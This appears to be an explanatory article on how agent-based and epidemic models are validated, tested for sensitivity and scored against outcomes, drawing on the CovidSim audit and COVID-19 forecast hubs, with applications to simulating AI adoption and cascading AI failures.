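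That last doubt applies more strongly to AI, where modellers have shorter records and even more choices to make. Still, economists seem to be growing more accepting of agent-based models. The Santa Fe Institute titled a 2025 publication *Agent-based models move into the economic mainstream*, but the institute helped develop the method and is not a neutral observer.

### Better data and stricter tests

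Defenders reply that much of this criticism describes older models. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona point to newer models that start from detailed data about individual people and firms. Modellers build a *synthetic population*, a set of simulated households in which ages, incomes and jobs occur in the same combinations as in the real population. One model of the COVID-19 pandemic simulated half a million people in the New York area and used mobile-phone records to represent where they went, so its modellers did not have to invent rules for commuting and shopping.

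Models with detailed populations can be tested more strictly. The New York model reproduced an unusual feature of the pandemic recession, in which high-income people lost fewer jobs than low-income people but cut their spending more. Few models would produce this by accident, so it is better evidence for the model than a match with total spending. Building in such detail takes a lot of work, and Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say that a team may write more code to prepare the data than to run the model.

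Researchers have also begun to compare the causal relationships in models with those in real data. Fagiolo and colleagues describe a method by Guerini and Moneta, who estimated which economic variables affect which others in American data from 1959 to 2014 and did the same for the output of an agent-based model. The direction of the effects, positive or negative, agreed in 65% to 80% of cases, depending on the statistical method. This is encouraging but not overwhelming, since random guessing would get about half the directions right. When the size of the effects had to match as well, agreement was 59% to 73%.

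Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona put most weight on out-of-sample tests, in which the modeller fits the model to some years and compares its forecasts with data from later years. At least one agent-based model has competed with standard models on such a test. These tests are good at exposing a model that has memorised its data, as the cubic curve did, but they do not solve the problem of equifinality. If a modeller fitted models A and B to the first twelve months and tested them on the next twelve, with no change of policy, both would pass perfectly.

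Tesfatsion, in *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes checks of a model's inputs and internal processes from checks of how well it fits old data and forecasts new data. Only a check of the processes would separate models A and B, by testing whether firms really do watch one another. The same applies to a 2012 model of the housing market in Washington, D.C., whose results suggested that stricter limits on mortgages would have restrained the bubble far better than higher interest rates. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona trust this conclusion because the model first reproduced the actual market from 1997 to 2009. That is a good reason to prefer it to a model that did not, but models A and B also reproduced the past and still implied different policies.

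Defenders of agent-based models also reply that conventional economic models have identification problems too, meaning that the data cannot settle which parameter values or causes are correct. Many central banks use *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* models, in which households and firms plan ahead and markets balance. Fagiolo and colleagues note that in these models as well, a prior can hide the fact that the data are uninformative. *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation* adds that economists usually decide which variable causes which by borrowing assumptions from the theory they are testing, so the test is not severe. These are fair points against anyone who rejects agent-based models while trusting conventional ones without question, but they give no reason to trust either kind on a question that the data leave open. Fagiolo and colleagues conclude that validation may show that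 a model is bad but can never establish that it is correct.

### Data that could separate explanations of AI adoption

Both models fit the curve from surveys of the share of firms that use AI, so the fit does not show which is right. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a similar difficulty with jobs. It may not be possible to tell from unemployment and wage figures how hard people look for work, but adding data on how long they search and how quickly employers fill vacancies helps to separate the behaviour of workers from that of firms. For AI adoption, the most useful additions would be dated records of what each firm paid, when it adopted and which other firms it dealt with.

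Sudden price changes would be especially useful for telling the two models apart. If vendors cut the price by 20% overnight at month 12, adoption in model B jumps from 37% to 59%, while in model A it stays on its old curve. Real firms would need time to react, but a clear rise in adoption over the following months, compared with an industry whose prices had not changed, would be evidence for model B.

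Evidence of imitation is harder to get. Firms may adopt AI soon after their trading partners do, but partners are often similar firms that would have adopted at about the same time anyway. A researcher could avoid this problem with an experiment that gives free AI to randomly chosen firms and tests whether their partners then adopt sooner than the partners of other firms.

Such an experiment should track the firms' competitors separately, because competition is a third possible mechanism and matters most for gradual disempowerment. If only direct competitors respond, firms are probably adopting AI to avoid losing business. In that case, a ban on publicity would do little, and a firm that held back on its own would lose business. If firms that do not compete respond just as strongly, imitation or shared information is the more likely explanation.

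Adoption figures are also a poor measure of *delegation*, which is how far people let AI make decisions. Two firms may both count as users even if one has AI draft letters and the other lets it approve loans. To measure delegation, researchers would need records of individual tasks that show what the AI proposed, whether a person changed it, how long that person spent on it and whether the result was correct. AI companies and employers hold most of these records and have privacy and commercial reasons not to share them.

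Even with such records, a fall in checking could have several causes. People may check less because the AI has become more reliable, because they are short of time, because their colleagues don't check or because they have lost the skill to do so. An employer could separate these by varying one condition at a time for randomly chosen teams:

| What the employer changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
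| Plants a known number of errors in the AI's answers | People adjust their checking to the AI's reliability |
| Relaxes deadlines | People are short of time |
| Shows how often colleagues check | People copy one another |
| Withdraws the AI for a week | People can no longer do the task themselves |

Researchers could use the size of each response as a model parameter, instead of choosing a number to fit a curve. The Lucas critique still applies, since people may behave differently once AI does most of the work around them. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the measurements as adoption spreads. Some comparisons will become impossible if they wait. At 37% adoption, there are still plenty of firms without AI to use as a comparison group, but at 95% the few that remain will probably be unusual.

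## Measuring how much the answer depends on the assumptions

Even good experiments on how people copy one another or check an AI's answers would leave a modeller with a range for each parameter, and a simulation can turn a narrow range of inputs into a wide range of outputs. This happens most readily when one event causes more events of the same kind. Suppose that each failure of an AI system triggers *R* further failures on average. The first failure leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

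1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

The total number of failures is 5 when *R* is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. Even if researchers had narrowed *R* down to between 0.8 and 0.95, a difference of only 19%, their forecast would still range from 5 failures to 20. The same 19% matters far less when failures seldom spread. If *R* is between 0.4 and 0.475, the total is between 1.7 and 1.9.

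The formula stops working when *R* reaches 1, because each failure then causes another on average. Above 1, failures can multiply until few systems are left to fail. Someone who knows only that *R* is between 0.9 and 1.1 can't say whether to expect about ten failures or the collapse of the whole network. Epidemics have the same threshold. In epidemiology, *R* is the average number of people each infected person infects, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is its value at the start, before anyone is immune or takes precautions.

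### Varying one input or all of them

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the output changes when inputs or assumptions change. The method that takes the least computing changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their usual values. It can miss a danger that arises only when two things go wrong together, as can switching off agents' rules one at a time.

Suppose a company loses $100 million if its human reviewers and its automatic monitor both miss a fault, and nothing if either catches it. In the modeller's usual run, both work. Switching off either one alone makes no difference because the other still catches the fault, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) therefore prefers *global* sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together, for highly non-linear models.

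In a global analysis, the modeller gives each input a range of plausible values, runs the simulation for many combinations and works out how much of the spread in the output comes from each input. The usual measure is the *first-order Sobol index*. For an input *x<sub>i</sub>* and an output *q*, it is

*S<sub>i</sub>* = Var(E[*q* | *x<sub>i</sub>*]) / Var(*q*).

To calculate the numerator, modellers hold *x<sub>i</sub>* at one value and average the output over all the other inputs. They repeat this for other values of *x<sub>i</sub>*, then take the variance of those averages. Dividing this by the total variance of the output gives the share of the variance that *x<sub>i</sub>* accounts for by itself.

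If each safeguard works half the time, independently of the other, the company takes the loss in a quarter of the runs. The total variance of the loss, measured in millions of dollars, is 1,875. The average loss is 50 with the reviewers off and 0 with them on. The variance of those two averages is 625, so the reviewers' index is 625/1,875, or one third. The monitor's index is also one third, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the combination of the two. A *total-effect index*, which *SSRCA* (2025) applies to agent-based models, adds such combinations to an input's own share, which gives two thirds for each safeguard.

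Combinations of parameters can account for most of the variation in a model's results. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) attributed 55% of the variance in a simulated ecosystem's results to pairs of parameters acting together.

Sobol indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If two inputs have equal, linear effects and the same range, each has an index of 50%. Doubling the range of one quadruples its variance and raises its index to 80%, though nothing else in the model has changed. A high index may mean that an input has a strong effect or just that little is known about its value, and either is a reason to measure it.

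### Parameters, structure and scenarios

CovidSim simulates individuals who meet at home, at school, at work and in the community. A team at Imperial College London adapted it from a model of pandemic influenza. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used it to project deaths under various combinations of restrictions, and their results helped turn British policy towards suppressing the virus. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later commissioned an independent audit of the program.

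The auditors, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, separated three kinds of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | What is in doubt | Example in CovidSim | Example in a simulation of AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | the value of a number | days before an infected person becomes infectious | how often users catch an AI's mistakes |
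| Structural | which processes the model should contain | spread inside hospitals and care homes | users abandoning a supplier they distrust |
| Scenario | the conditions under which the model runs | which restrictions apply, and when | whether a law makes AI developers liable |

The line between parameters and scenarios is partly a convention. *R*<sub>0</sub> could have been treated as a parameter, but Edeling and colleagues counted it as part of the scenario because Ferguson and colleagues had reported separate results for each value. This choice affected what the audit could find, because *R*<sub>0</sub> stayed fixed within each scenario.

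### The audit of CovidSim

The audit went through these steps:

1. Edeling and colleagues counted 940 input parameters. Many of them, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations of the time.
2. With advice from CovidSim's developers, they picked 60 to vary in exploratory runs.
3. An algorithm identified the parameters that deserved a closer look, which left 19.
4. They gave each of the 19 a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in it as equally likely.
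5. They ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, on a supercomputer.

Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 parameters would have taken more than a billion runs. The algorithm avoided this by starting with one value for each parameter and adding more where they changed the output most. It still could not have handled all 940 parameters, so experts used their judgement to choose 60.

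Both scenarios combined home isolation of suspected cases, quarantine of their households, social distancing for everyone, and school and university closures. The distancing and closures began when the weekly number of new intensive-care cases rose above one threshold and stopped when it fell below another.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| *R*<sub>0</sub> | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases to start / stop | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
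| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Variance from the three main parameters | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance from all 19 parameters acting singly | just under 80% | about 90% |

For the stricter scenario, Ferguson and colleagues projected 8,700 deaths over two years. The average in the audit was roughly twice that, with a long tail of results reaching five or six times the original figure. Ferguson and colleagues published no figure for exactly the looser scenario, but their two closest figures are 48,000 and 51,000. In the audit, a single run with the usual settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with other plausible settings reached that number in fewer than 200.

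Some of the gap between the average and the original figure may arise because some of the audit's ranges aren't centered on CovidSim's usual values. CovidSim usually assumes a one-day delay before a suspected case starts isolating. The audit's range of 0.5 to 3.5 days averages two, and a longer delay means more infections. The range for compliance with household quarantine has the opposite effect, since it runs from the usual 50% up to 90% and higher compliance means fewer infections.

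"Relative spread" in the table is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so quantities measured in days can be compared with quantities measured in deaths. The amplification is the spread of the output divided by the average spread of the inputs. A factor of 3 therefore compares the joint effect of 19 uncertain inputs with the average spread of one. Simply multiplying nine independent inputs, each with a relative spread of 0.195, would give an amplification of about 3.2. The factor of 3 is good evidence that deaths were hard to predict from these inputs, but weaker evidence that CovidSim was unusually unstable.

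The three main parameters were the *latent period* (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before case isolation. The latent period mattered most at the beginning, and only briefly. Parameters for contacts in particular places had little effect.

Edeling and colleagues also ran 81 combinations of random seeds while keeping the parameters fixed. Predicted deaths varied far less than when they changed the parameters. A modeller who reports only the spread across seeds may therefore leave out most of the uncertainty. The *p*-value in Yuan and colleagues' insurance simulation has this weakness.

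### Why the range missed the recorded deaths

Both scenarios gave a wide range of predicted deaths, but neither range included the number the United Kingdom actually recorded. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few deaths, and the looser one came closer. The simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both, so Edeling and colleagues concluded that the real one must have begun earlier than Ferguson and colleagues had assumed.

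Varying the 19 parameters could not fix this, because the starting conditions and *R*<sub>0</sub> were not among them. If infections double every five days, a simulated epidemic that starts ten days late has only a quarter of the right number of infections on any day of its early growth. Changing the quarantine or distancing parameters can't make up the difference, because they have no effect until those measures begin. More runs would only have estimated the same misplaced range more precisely.

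CovidSim's structure was also flawed because it did not explicitly represent spread in hospitals and care homes, where a significant fraction of infections occurred. Edeling and colleagues suggest this as another reason why its forecasts were low. Changing the existing parameters could not properly represent those infections.

They tried to repair the scenario by using hospital data to estimate how many weekly intensive-care cases there were when the real restrictions were in place and when the stay-at-home order ended. Another 3,000 runs with the resulting triggers, 238 and 46, gave much the same results. They thought adjusting *R*<sub>0</sub> and the starting conditions would work better, but that would be calibration, and deaths used to calibrate the model can't also be used to test it. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the model, because the simulated government lifted distancing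 and school closures together, which Britain never did.

### Which conclusions were less sensitive

Edeling and colleagues point out that Report 9's modellers never claimed their settings would match deaths in the months ahead. The report's main message was that a government would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Peter Coveney, who led the audit, told the University of Amsterdam (2020) that the Imperial team "did the best job possible under the circumstances". In an article on the audit, Edeling and Crommelin write that "none of this is an argument against modelling". They want modellers to put error bars on simulated results, as experimenters do on measurements.

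The original figures support this defence. Ferguson and colleagues reported results for 20 combinations of *R*<sub>0</sub> and starting trigger. With all four measures, deaths ranged from 5,600 to 48,000, more than an eightfold difference. With no measures, they ranged from 410,000 to 550,000, and in every combination doing nothing led to at least 11 times as many deaths as taking all four. The model was therefore a poor guide to how many people would die but a much better guide to whether to act at all, assuming that its structure was roughly right.

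Finer comparisons were less secure. Ferguson and colleagues state that the relative effectiveness of different policies is insensitive to *R*<sub>0</sub>, but one ranking in their own tables reverses. They simulated a temporary package of case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s, with and without closing schools and universities. When the package started after 100 intensive-care cases, its effect on peak demand for intensive-care beds was:

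| | Reduction without closures | Reduction with closures |
|---|---|---|
| *R*<sub>0</sub> = 2.4 | 67% | 69% |
| *R*<sub>0</sub> = 2.2 | 69% | 48% |

Presumably the closures held the milder epidemic back so well that few people became immune, and it returned in force once the restrictions ended.

Fixed limits cause a similar problem. The same report put Britain's surge capacity at about 5,000 intensive-care beds. With all four measures and the latest trigger, peak demand was 4,900 beds if *R*<sub>0</sub> was 2.4 and 5,600 if it was 2.6. Edeling and Crommelin warn that even when a single forecast falls below such a limit, there can be a substantial chance of crossing it.

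### Comparing several models instead

In September 2020, SPI-M-O (2020), a committee of modelling groups that advised the British government, drafted its own list of influential unknowns. For long-term projections, it listed how long immunity lasts, how much people differ in susceptibility, and future behaviour and policy, which it called "unknowable but hugely influential". For the effect of restrictions, it listed transmission by people without symptoms and how far the public would comply.

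The committee had not yet formally estimated how much any of these mattered. It argued that its habit of comparing several models "overcomes formal sensitivity analyses to a large extent". This argument has some merit, because models built by different groups can differ in structure, and varying the parameters of one program can't test the effect of those differences. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official British report on the pandemic, recommends using at least three models for the same reason.

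But models can agree because they share a mistake. The committee's draft notes that most COVID-19 models treated immunity after infection as perfect for the whole period they covered, typically 12 to 18 months. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, adds that models typically hold people's behaviour constant except where restrictions change it. Comparing models that share these assumptions cannot show what would happen without them. Ferguson also told a committee of the UK Parliament that when groups disagreed, it was mostly because of how they interpreted the data rather than because of the models themselves.

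Ferguson stressed in his statement to the inquiry that sensitivity analysis presents uncertainty and does not reduce it, but it can show which measurement would. SPI-M-O describes a *value of information* study, which estimates how much of the uncertainty in a result would disappear if one input were known exactly. In one model, two unknowns, the share of infected people who die and the accuracy of blood tests for past infection, accounted for over 90% of the uncertainty about how many people caught the virus on 22 March 2020. A government that wanted to know how far the virus had spread by then would have done better to pay for studies of those two numbers than for a more detailed simulation.

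### Auditing a simulation of AI risk

A comparable audit of a simulation in which AI failures spread between firms would vary at least the following:

- *Parameters*, such as how often users check an AI's answers, how strongly they copy one another and how large a loss each firm can absorb.
- *Structure*, including whether firms adopt AI through imitation or in response to price, which reconstruction of the network the program uses, and whether copies of one AI system count as many agents or one. If language models play the agents, the choice of model and the layout of the personas belong here too.
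- *Scenarios*, such as how fast AI improves, whether regulators step in and whether the first shock hits one firm or many.

The auditor would then repeat the parameter analysis for each combination of structure and scenario. Two explanations of adoption, two networks, two ways of counting agents and three scenarios make 24 versions, or 72,000 runs at CovidSim's rate of 3,000 each. If each run has 1,000 language-model agents making 100 decisions apiece, the analysis would take 7.2 billion calls to a language model. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* reports that long run times can make a meaningful global analysis unfeasible in biology too.

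A common workaround is to fit a *surrogate*, a statistical approximation that takes little compute, to a limited number of runs and analyse that instead. However, *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* reports that classification errors in the bandicoot study fell mainly at the boundary between runs where the predators survived and runs where they died out. For AI risk, people most want to know about the corresponding boundary, between contained failures and a general collapse.

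Sobol indices don't help much there either. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that they don't reveal qualitative changes in a model's behaviour, or regions where different inputs lead to the same outcome (equifinality). If *R* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.1, a third of the runs lie above the threshold of 1, and the average number of failures depends heavily on how many systems the modeller included. An auditor should therefore also report how often the runs cross the threshold and which inputs push them over it.

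Standard Sobol analysis also assumes that the inputs vary independently. In practice people probably check an AI less as it becomes more reliable, so independent sampling would use many runs on unlikely combinations. Some inputs exist only under certain conditions. AI insurance, for example, has a price only if someone sells it. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026) studied a simulation of wheat farming in which the size of a third dose of fertiliser matters only to farmers who apply three. Using a different measure of dependence from Sobol's, they found that the third dose accounted for 8.7% of the influence on yield across all runs, the least of the three doses. After they corrected for its absence from three quarters of the runs, its share was 28%, the largest. An emergency shutdown rule that appears in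 only a few scenarios could look unimportant in an AI audit for the same reason.

The auditor would still miss any process that nobody thought to include. CovidSim's developers helped choose which parameters the audit varied. This was sensible because they knew the program best, but people who build a model are also likely to overlook what it leaves out. An audit of an AI simulation should let someone who disputes the simulation's conclusion set some of the parameter ranges and add a missing process, such as a fall in AI investment as displaced workers stop buying things.

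## Comparing forecasts with what happened

CovidSim's projected ranges missed Britain's recorded deaths, but one epidemic in one country is a small sample. Dozens of other teams forecast COVID-19 in many places, some every week, and researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of these forecasts with the outcomes. Economists have made a few similar comparisons.

### What makes a test fair

Forecasters should record their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise they may publish only the ones that turned out well. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes an archive of over 92 million predictions that teams submitted in real time, using 110 models. For *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022) also publicly registered their scoring method in advance, in October 2020.

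Testing a model on held-out data is a weaker substitute for checking a forecast made in advance. *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* (Bowie and Friston, 2025) illustrates this with a model of the British Covid-19 epidemic that calculates flows between groups of people rather than simulating individuals. Fitted to data up to September 2020, the model projected total cases, deaths and hospital admissions for the next 12 months, all to within about 5% of the recorded totals. But Bowie and Friston ran this test years later, using a model structure they had arrived at by November 2023 as more data came in. A forecast they made in 2022 put total confirmed cases and admissions by October 2023 at more than twice the recorded numbers.

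A forecast should also beat a baseline, such as predicting no change. If a town has 1,000 cases one week and 1,050 the next, a model that predicted 1,020 was off by only 3%, but this is less impressive given that predicting no change would have been off by only 5%.

Forecasters who give a range should say how often they expect it to contain the outcome. *Coverage* is how often it really does, so a forecaster's 95% ranges should have a coverage of about 95%. Coverage alone rewards vagueness, however, because a wide enough range always contains the outcome. Bracher and colleagues therefore used the *interval score*, which penalises both width and misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

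(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × *d*,

where *d* is how far outside the range the outcome fell, or zero if it fell inside. Lower scores are better. For a 50% range, α is 0.5, so the penalty is four points for each case outside the range. For a 95% range it is 40 points. Suppose four forecasters give 50% ranges for a week that turns out to have 1,000 cases:

| Forecaster | 50% range | Width | Distance outside | Score |
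|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 to 1,100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 970 to 990 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| C | 700 to 750 | 50 | 250 | 1,050 |
| D | 0 to 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

B scores best even though its range missed the outcome, because the range was narrow and missed only slightly. D's range contained the outcome but was too wide to be useful. Over many forecasts, forecasters get the best average score by giving the ranges they believe. Bracher and colleagues asked each team for a middle estimate and 11 ranges of different widths, and combined the results into a *weighted interval score*.

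### When a forecast depends on a policy

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) distinguishes forecasts of what will happen from scenarios, which describe what would happen if certain conditions held. Scenarios are much harder to score. Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if the government closes all schools and 30,000 if it closes none. The government then closes only secondary schools, and there are 18,000 admissions. Neither projection can be scored against that number, because neither condition was met.

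If the government closes all schools and there are 10,500 admissions, this confirms only the projection for closed schools. Nobody can observe how many admissions there would have been with the schools open, so the claim the government needed for its decision, that closing schools prevents 20,000 admissions, remains untested.

Governments seldom follow a simulated policy exactly. *Agent-Based Social Simulation of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021), a review of 126 early agent-based models, found that most of the models treated schools and workplaces as either fully open or fully closed. Some countries were discussing compromises, such as teaching half of each class at a time.

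When a forecast is conditional on a policy, the modeller can nearly always blame a miss on the policy. One way to prevent this is to ask for unconditional forecasts, in which the modeller must also predict what the government and the public will do. The US Forecast Hub did this, but *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that most teams still made assumptions about policy and behaviour. Only seven of the 28 models in the evaluation explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change. Even an unconditional forecast of a surge may score badly because people believed it and stayed at home, a feedback the paper also mentions.

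Modellers can also rerun the model afterwards with the policy the government actually chose. This is a fair test only if they froze the program and its other parameters in advance, since otherwise they could adjust them until the result matched what happened.

### Projections for 72 places

In mid-2020, a team planning where to hold vaccine trials needed to know which places would have many infections that autumn. The team used Covasim, an agent-based model in which 100,000 agents meet at home, school and work and in the community. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, later compared its projections with the recorded cases. The procedure was as follows:

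1. The modellers calibrated Covasim to past diagnoses and deaths in 72 cities, provinces and other places, mostly in the United States, Brazil and Europe.
2. For each place, they simulated five scenarios for 15 September to 31 October. In one, restrictions stayed the same. In the others, transmission rose by 10% or 20%, either six or ten weeks after the data ended. Where cases were already rising again, they simulated tighter restrictions instead.
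3. They took the middle result of each scenario, and used the lowest and highest of the five as the projected range.
4. After October, they checked whether the recorded number of cases lay inside the range.

The observed result fell within the projected range in 27 places and outside it in 45. The projection was too low in about 35 of those 45. For Paris, the team projected that between 0.41% and 0.52% of residents would test positive over 30 days, and 3.70% did. New York counted as a success, but its projected number of infections ran from 741 to 416,358, a range so wide that it would have been little help in choosing a trial site.

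The dates may explain part of this contrast. The data for Paris ended on 24 August, so the simulated changes took effect on 5 October and 2 November, and the second date was after the period had ended. The data for New York ended on 7 July, so every change had taken effect by 15 September and had time to compound. The dates might also explain the odd result that the projections did better in places where the data ended earlier, because those places may just have had wider ranges.

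Houdroge and colleagues then tested 17 possible reasons for success, including population density, poverty, testing rates and how well the model had fitted the earlier data. After they adjusted for other factors, only a correct assumption about future policy was a statistically significant predictor:

| Assumption about policy | Outcome inside range | Outcome outside range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 26 |
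| Incorrect | 2 | 19 |

An assumption counted as correct if restrictions changed in the assumed direction within a month of the assumed date. The adjusted odds of success were 15 times as high when the assumption was correct, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 209, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Houdroge and colleagues are not surprised that projections failed when the policy assumption was wrong, since a projection "is not inaccurate if the scenario never transpired". This is a reasonable defence for 19 of the 45 misses. In the other 26, the modellers correctly guessed the direction and approximate date of the policy change, but the projections still failed. Houdroge and colleagues suggest that the restrictions may have had more or less effect than the model assumed, or that people's behaviour changed in ways it did not include. How well the model had matched past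 cases and deaths did not significantly predict whether a projection succeeded, which is consistent with the economists' warnings about a good fit.

### Scenarios designed to be scored

The US Scenario Modeling Hub tried to make scenarios easier to test. Between February 2021 and November 2022, it organised 16 rounds of projections, each covering 12 to 52 weeks and combining the work of four to nine teams. Most rounds had four scenarios, made by pairing two values of one uncertain factor with two values of another, such as high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant of the virus. The organisers hoped the real value of each factor would lie between the two they had chosen. Howerton and colleagues found that this happened for 14 of the 19 factors they could check.

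New variants were the main problem. In seven of the hub's 14 published rounds, a variant the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projections. Omicron made one round obsolete before the hub could release it. The organisers also needed about five weeks to publish results once the scenarios were agreed, so part of each projection's useful life had passed by the time it was published.

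To judge the models separately from the scenarios, Howerton and colleagues removed the 79 weeks, out of 400, that came after an unexpected variant had taken over. For the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios closest to what had happened. Even then, a typical team's 95% ranges contained the outcome only 40% to 42% of the time. The ranges from an *ensemble*, which combined all the teams' projections, did so 78% to 80% of the time, and the ensemble was among the three best performers in 39 of 42 comparisons.

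This is a sensible way to find out whether an error came from the models. But it leaves out surprises, which would also have hurt a hospital that relied on the projections. The researchers also chose the closest scenarios after the fact, while a hospital manager would have had to choose among all four in advance.

### Early models of the Swedish epidemic

*Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* (Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues, 2022) is a review that began with 52 reports that seemed relevant. On closer reading, 29 did not meet the review's criteria, mostly because they contained no predictions, did not cover Sweden or used no Swedish data. Another 11 failed a check for bias, which left 12. Because predictions from Sweden's public health agency had influenced policy, the review also included four of the agency's reports that had failed the check.

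Only 11 of these 16 studies could be compared with what happened. The other five estimated total infections, which nobody had measured reliably because Sweden at first tested only people with severe symptoms. Four of the 11 had an average error below 30%, the limit for an "acceptable" forecast. (The abstract gives the limit as 20%, but two of the four had errors of 22% and 23%.) Two of the four were versions of the same model, and the more accurate version used data up to the end of May, after the peak it was supposed to predict.

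The two worst forecasts of intensive-care demand in Stockholm missed by 868% and 931%. They came from an early and a later version of a simulation by Gardner and colleagues, which *Agent-Based Social Simulation of the Covid-19 Pandemic* lists among its agent-based models. The health agency's forecasts, which did not come from that simulation, missed by 224% to 346%.

Gerlee and colleagues think the main reason is that most of the modellers were describing scenarios rather than making forecasts. One paper stated that its aim was to create scenarios, but used "predict" or "prediction" 16 times. Scoring scenarios as forecasts is somewhat unfair to the modellers, who may never have expected their assumptions to hold. The mixed wording was also unfair to readers, who could not tell whether a curve showed the most likely future or one of several possibilities.

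### Agent-based models against their rivals

The most direct comparison comes from Germany and Poland, where 14 teams submitted forecasts from 15 models every week from January to March 2021. All the teams forecast the same outcomes on the same dates, up to four weeks ahead. Two of the models, both from Poland, were agent-based. Bracher and colleagues compared them all with three simple baselines and with an ensemble that took the median of the teams' forecasts. These are some of the results for new cases in Poland:

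| | Score, one week ahead | Score, two weeks ahead | Coverage of 95% ranges, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no change | 9,736 | 22,709 | 42% |
| Baseline: recent trend continues | 5,992 | 22,165 | 58% |
| Ensemble | 4,403 | 16,241 | 83% |
| MIMUW-StochSEIR (not agent-based) | 4,028 | 15,347 | 33% |
| MOCOS-agent1 (agent-based) | 4,978 | 11,380 | 67% |
| ICM-agentModel (agent-based) | 15,824 | 18,098 | 100% |

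One week ahead, the best model was MIMUW-StochSEIR, a *compartmental* model. Such models divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate the flows between them. ICM-agentModel did worse than "no change", partly because its team missed a week and was given the worst score of any model for that week. Two weeks ahead, MOCOS-agent1 was clearly the best, with a score half that of "no change". Bracher and colleagues report that both agent-based models did considerably better than the ensemble at longer ranges.

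Much of this success came from one event. In late March, most models and the ensemble predicted that Polish cases would keep rising, but cases peaked in the week ending 3 April. Both agent-based models forecast the downturn. Their teams had expected the government to tighten restrictions on 27 March and could learn from earlier Polish restrictions. They also thought the season might help lower cases. So the teams' judgement about policy contributed to the result along with the simulations, much as wrong judgements had made the projections for the 72 places worse.

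Correctly forecasting one turning point is weak evidence of a model's skill. Bracher and colleagues warn that judging forecasters only by dramatic events favours those who always predict change. Another model in the comparison was the first to forecast the German upturn of early 2021, but during the preceding decline it had predicted upturns that did not happen.

The results were also worse in a less stable period, autumn 2020, when restrictions changed rapidly and most models struggled to beat a forecast of "no change" in cases. Over both periods together, even the ensemble failed to beat that forecast three and four weeks ahead. Its 95% ranges for cases four weeks ahead contained the outcome in 13 of 19 weeks in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. The US Forecast Hub had similar problems and for a time stopped publishing ensemble forecasts of cases more than one week ahead.

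How good a model looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. German cases levelled off in November 2020, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. In early 2021 cases fell and then rose for weeks at a time, so many models easily beat "no change" but did little better than a baseline that extended the recent trend. Someone who picks the baseline afterwards can make almost any model look good or bad. Bracher and colleagues avoided this by choosing all three of their baselines beforehand.

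### The record of simpler models

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 79 weeks of death forecasts for the United States as a whole and 54 states and territories, and found that the ensemble was more accurate than every model that contributed to it. Gerlee and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation of the same hub, only about half of the individual models beat a naive forecast.

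Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023) tested very simple forecasting methods in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*. From March to November 2020, they published weekly forecasts of deaths for dozens of countries, using three models that needed only daily counts of cases and deaths. All three assumed, roughly, that the epidemic would continue as it had recently. Across 81 countries, the combined forecasts one week ahead had an average error of 40% of the recorded deaths. The 50% ranges contained 59% of the outcomes and the 95% ranges contained 89%, close to what they should contain.

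Bhatia and colleagues also compared these forecasts with a forecast of no change. The models did better in about three quarters of weeks when deaths were definitely rising or definitely falling, but the no-change forecast did better in about three quarters of weeks when the trend was unclear. In a separate set of longer forecasts, the average error grew from 40% one week ahead to 260% four weeks ahead, though a few extreme misses account for much of that increase. They considered the errors beyond four weeks unacceptably high.

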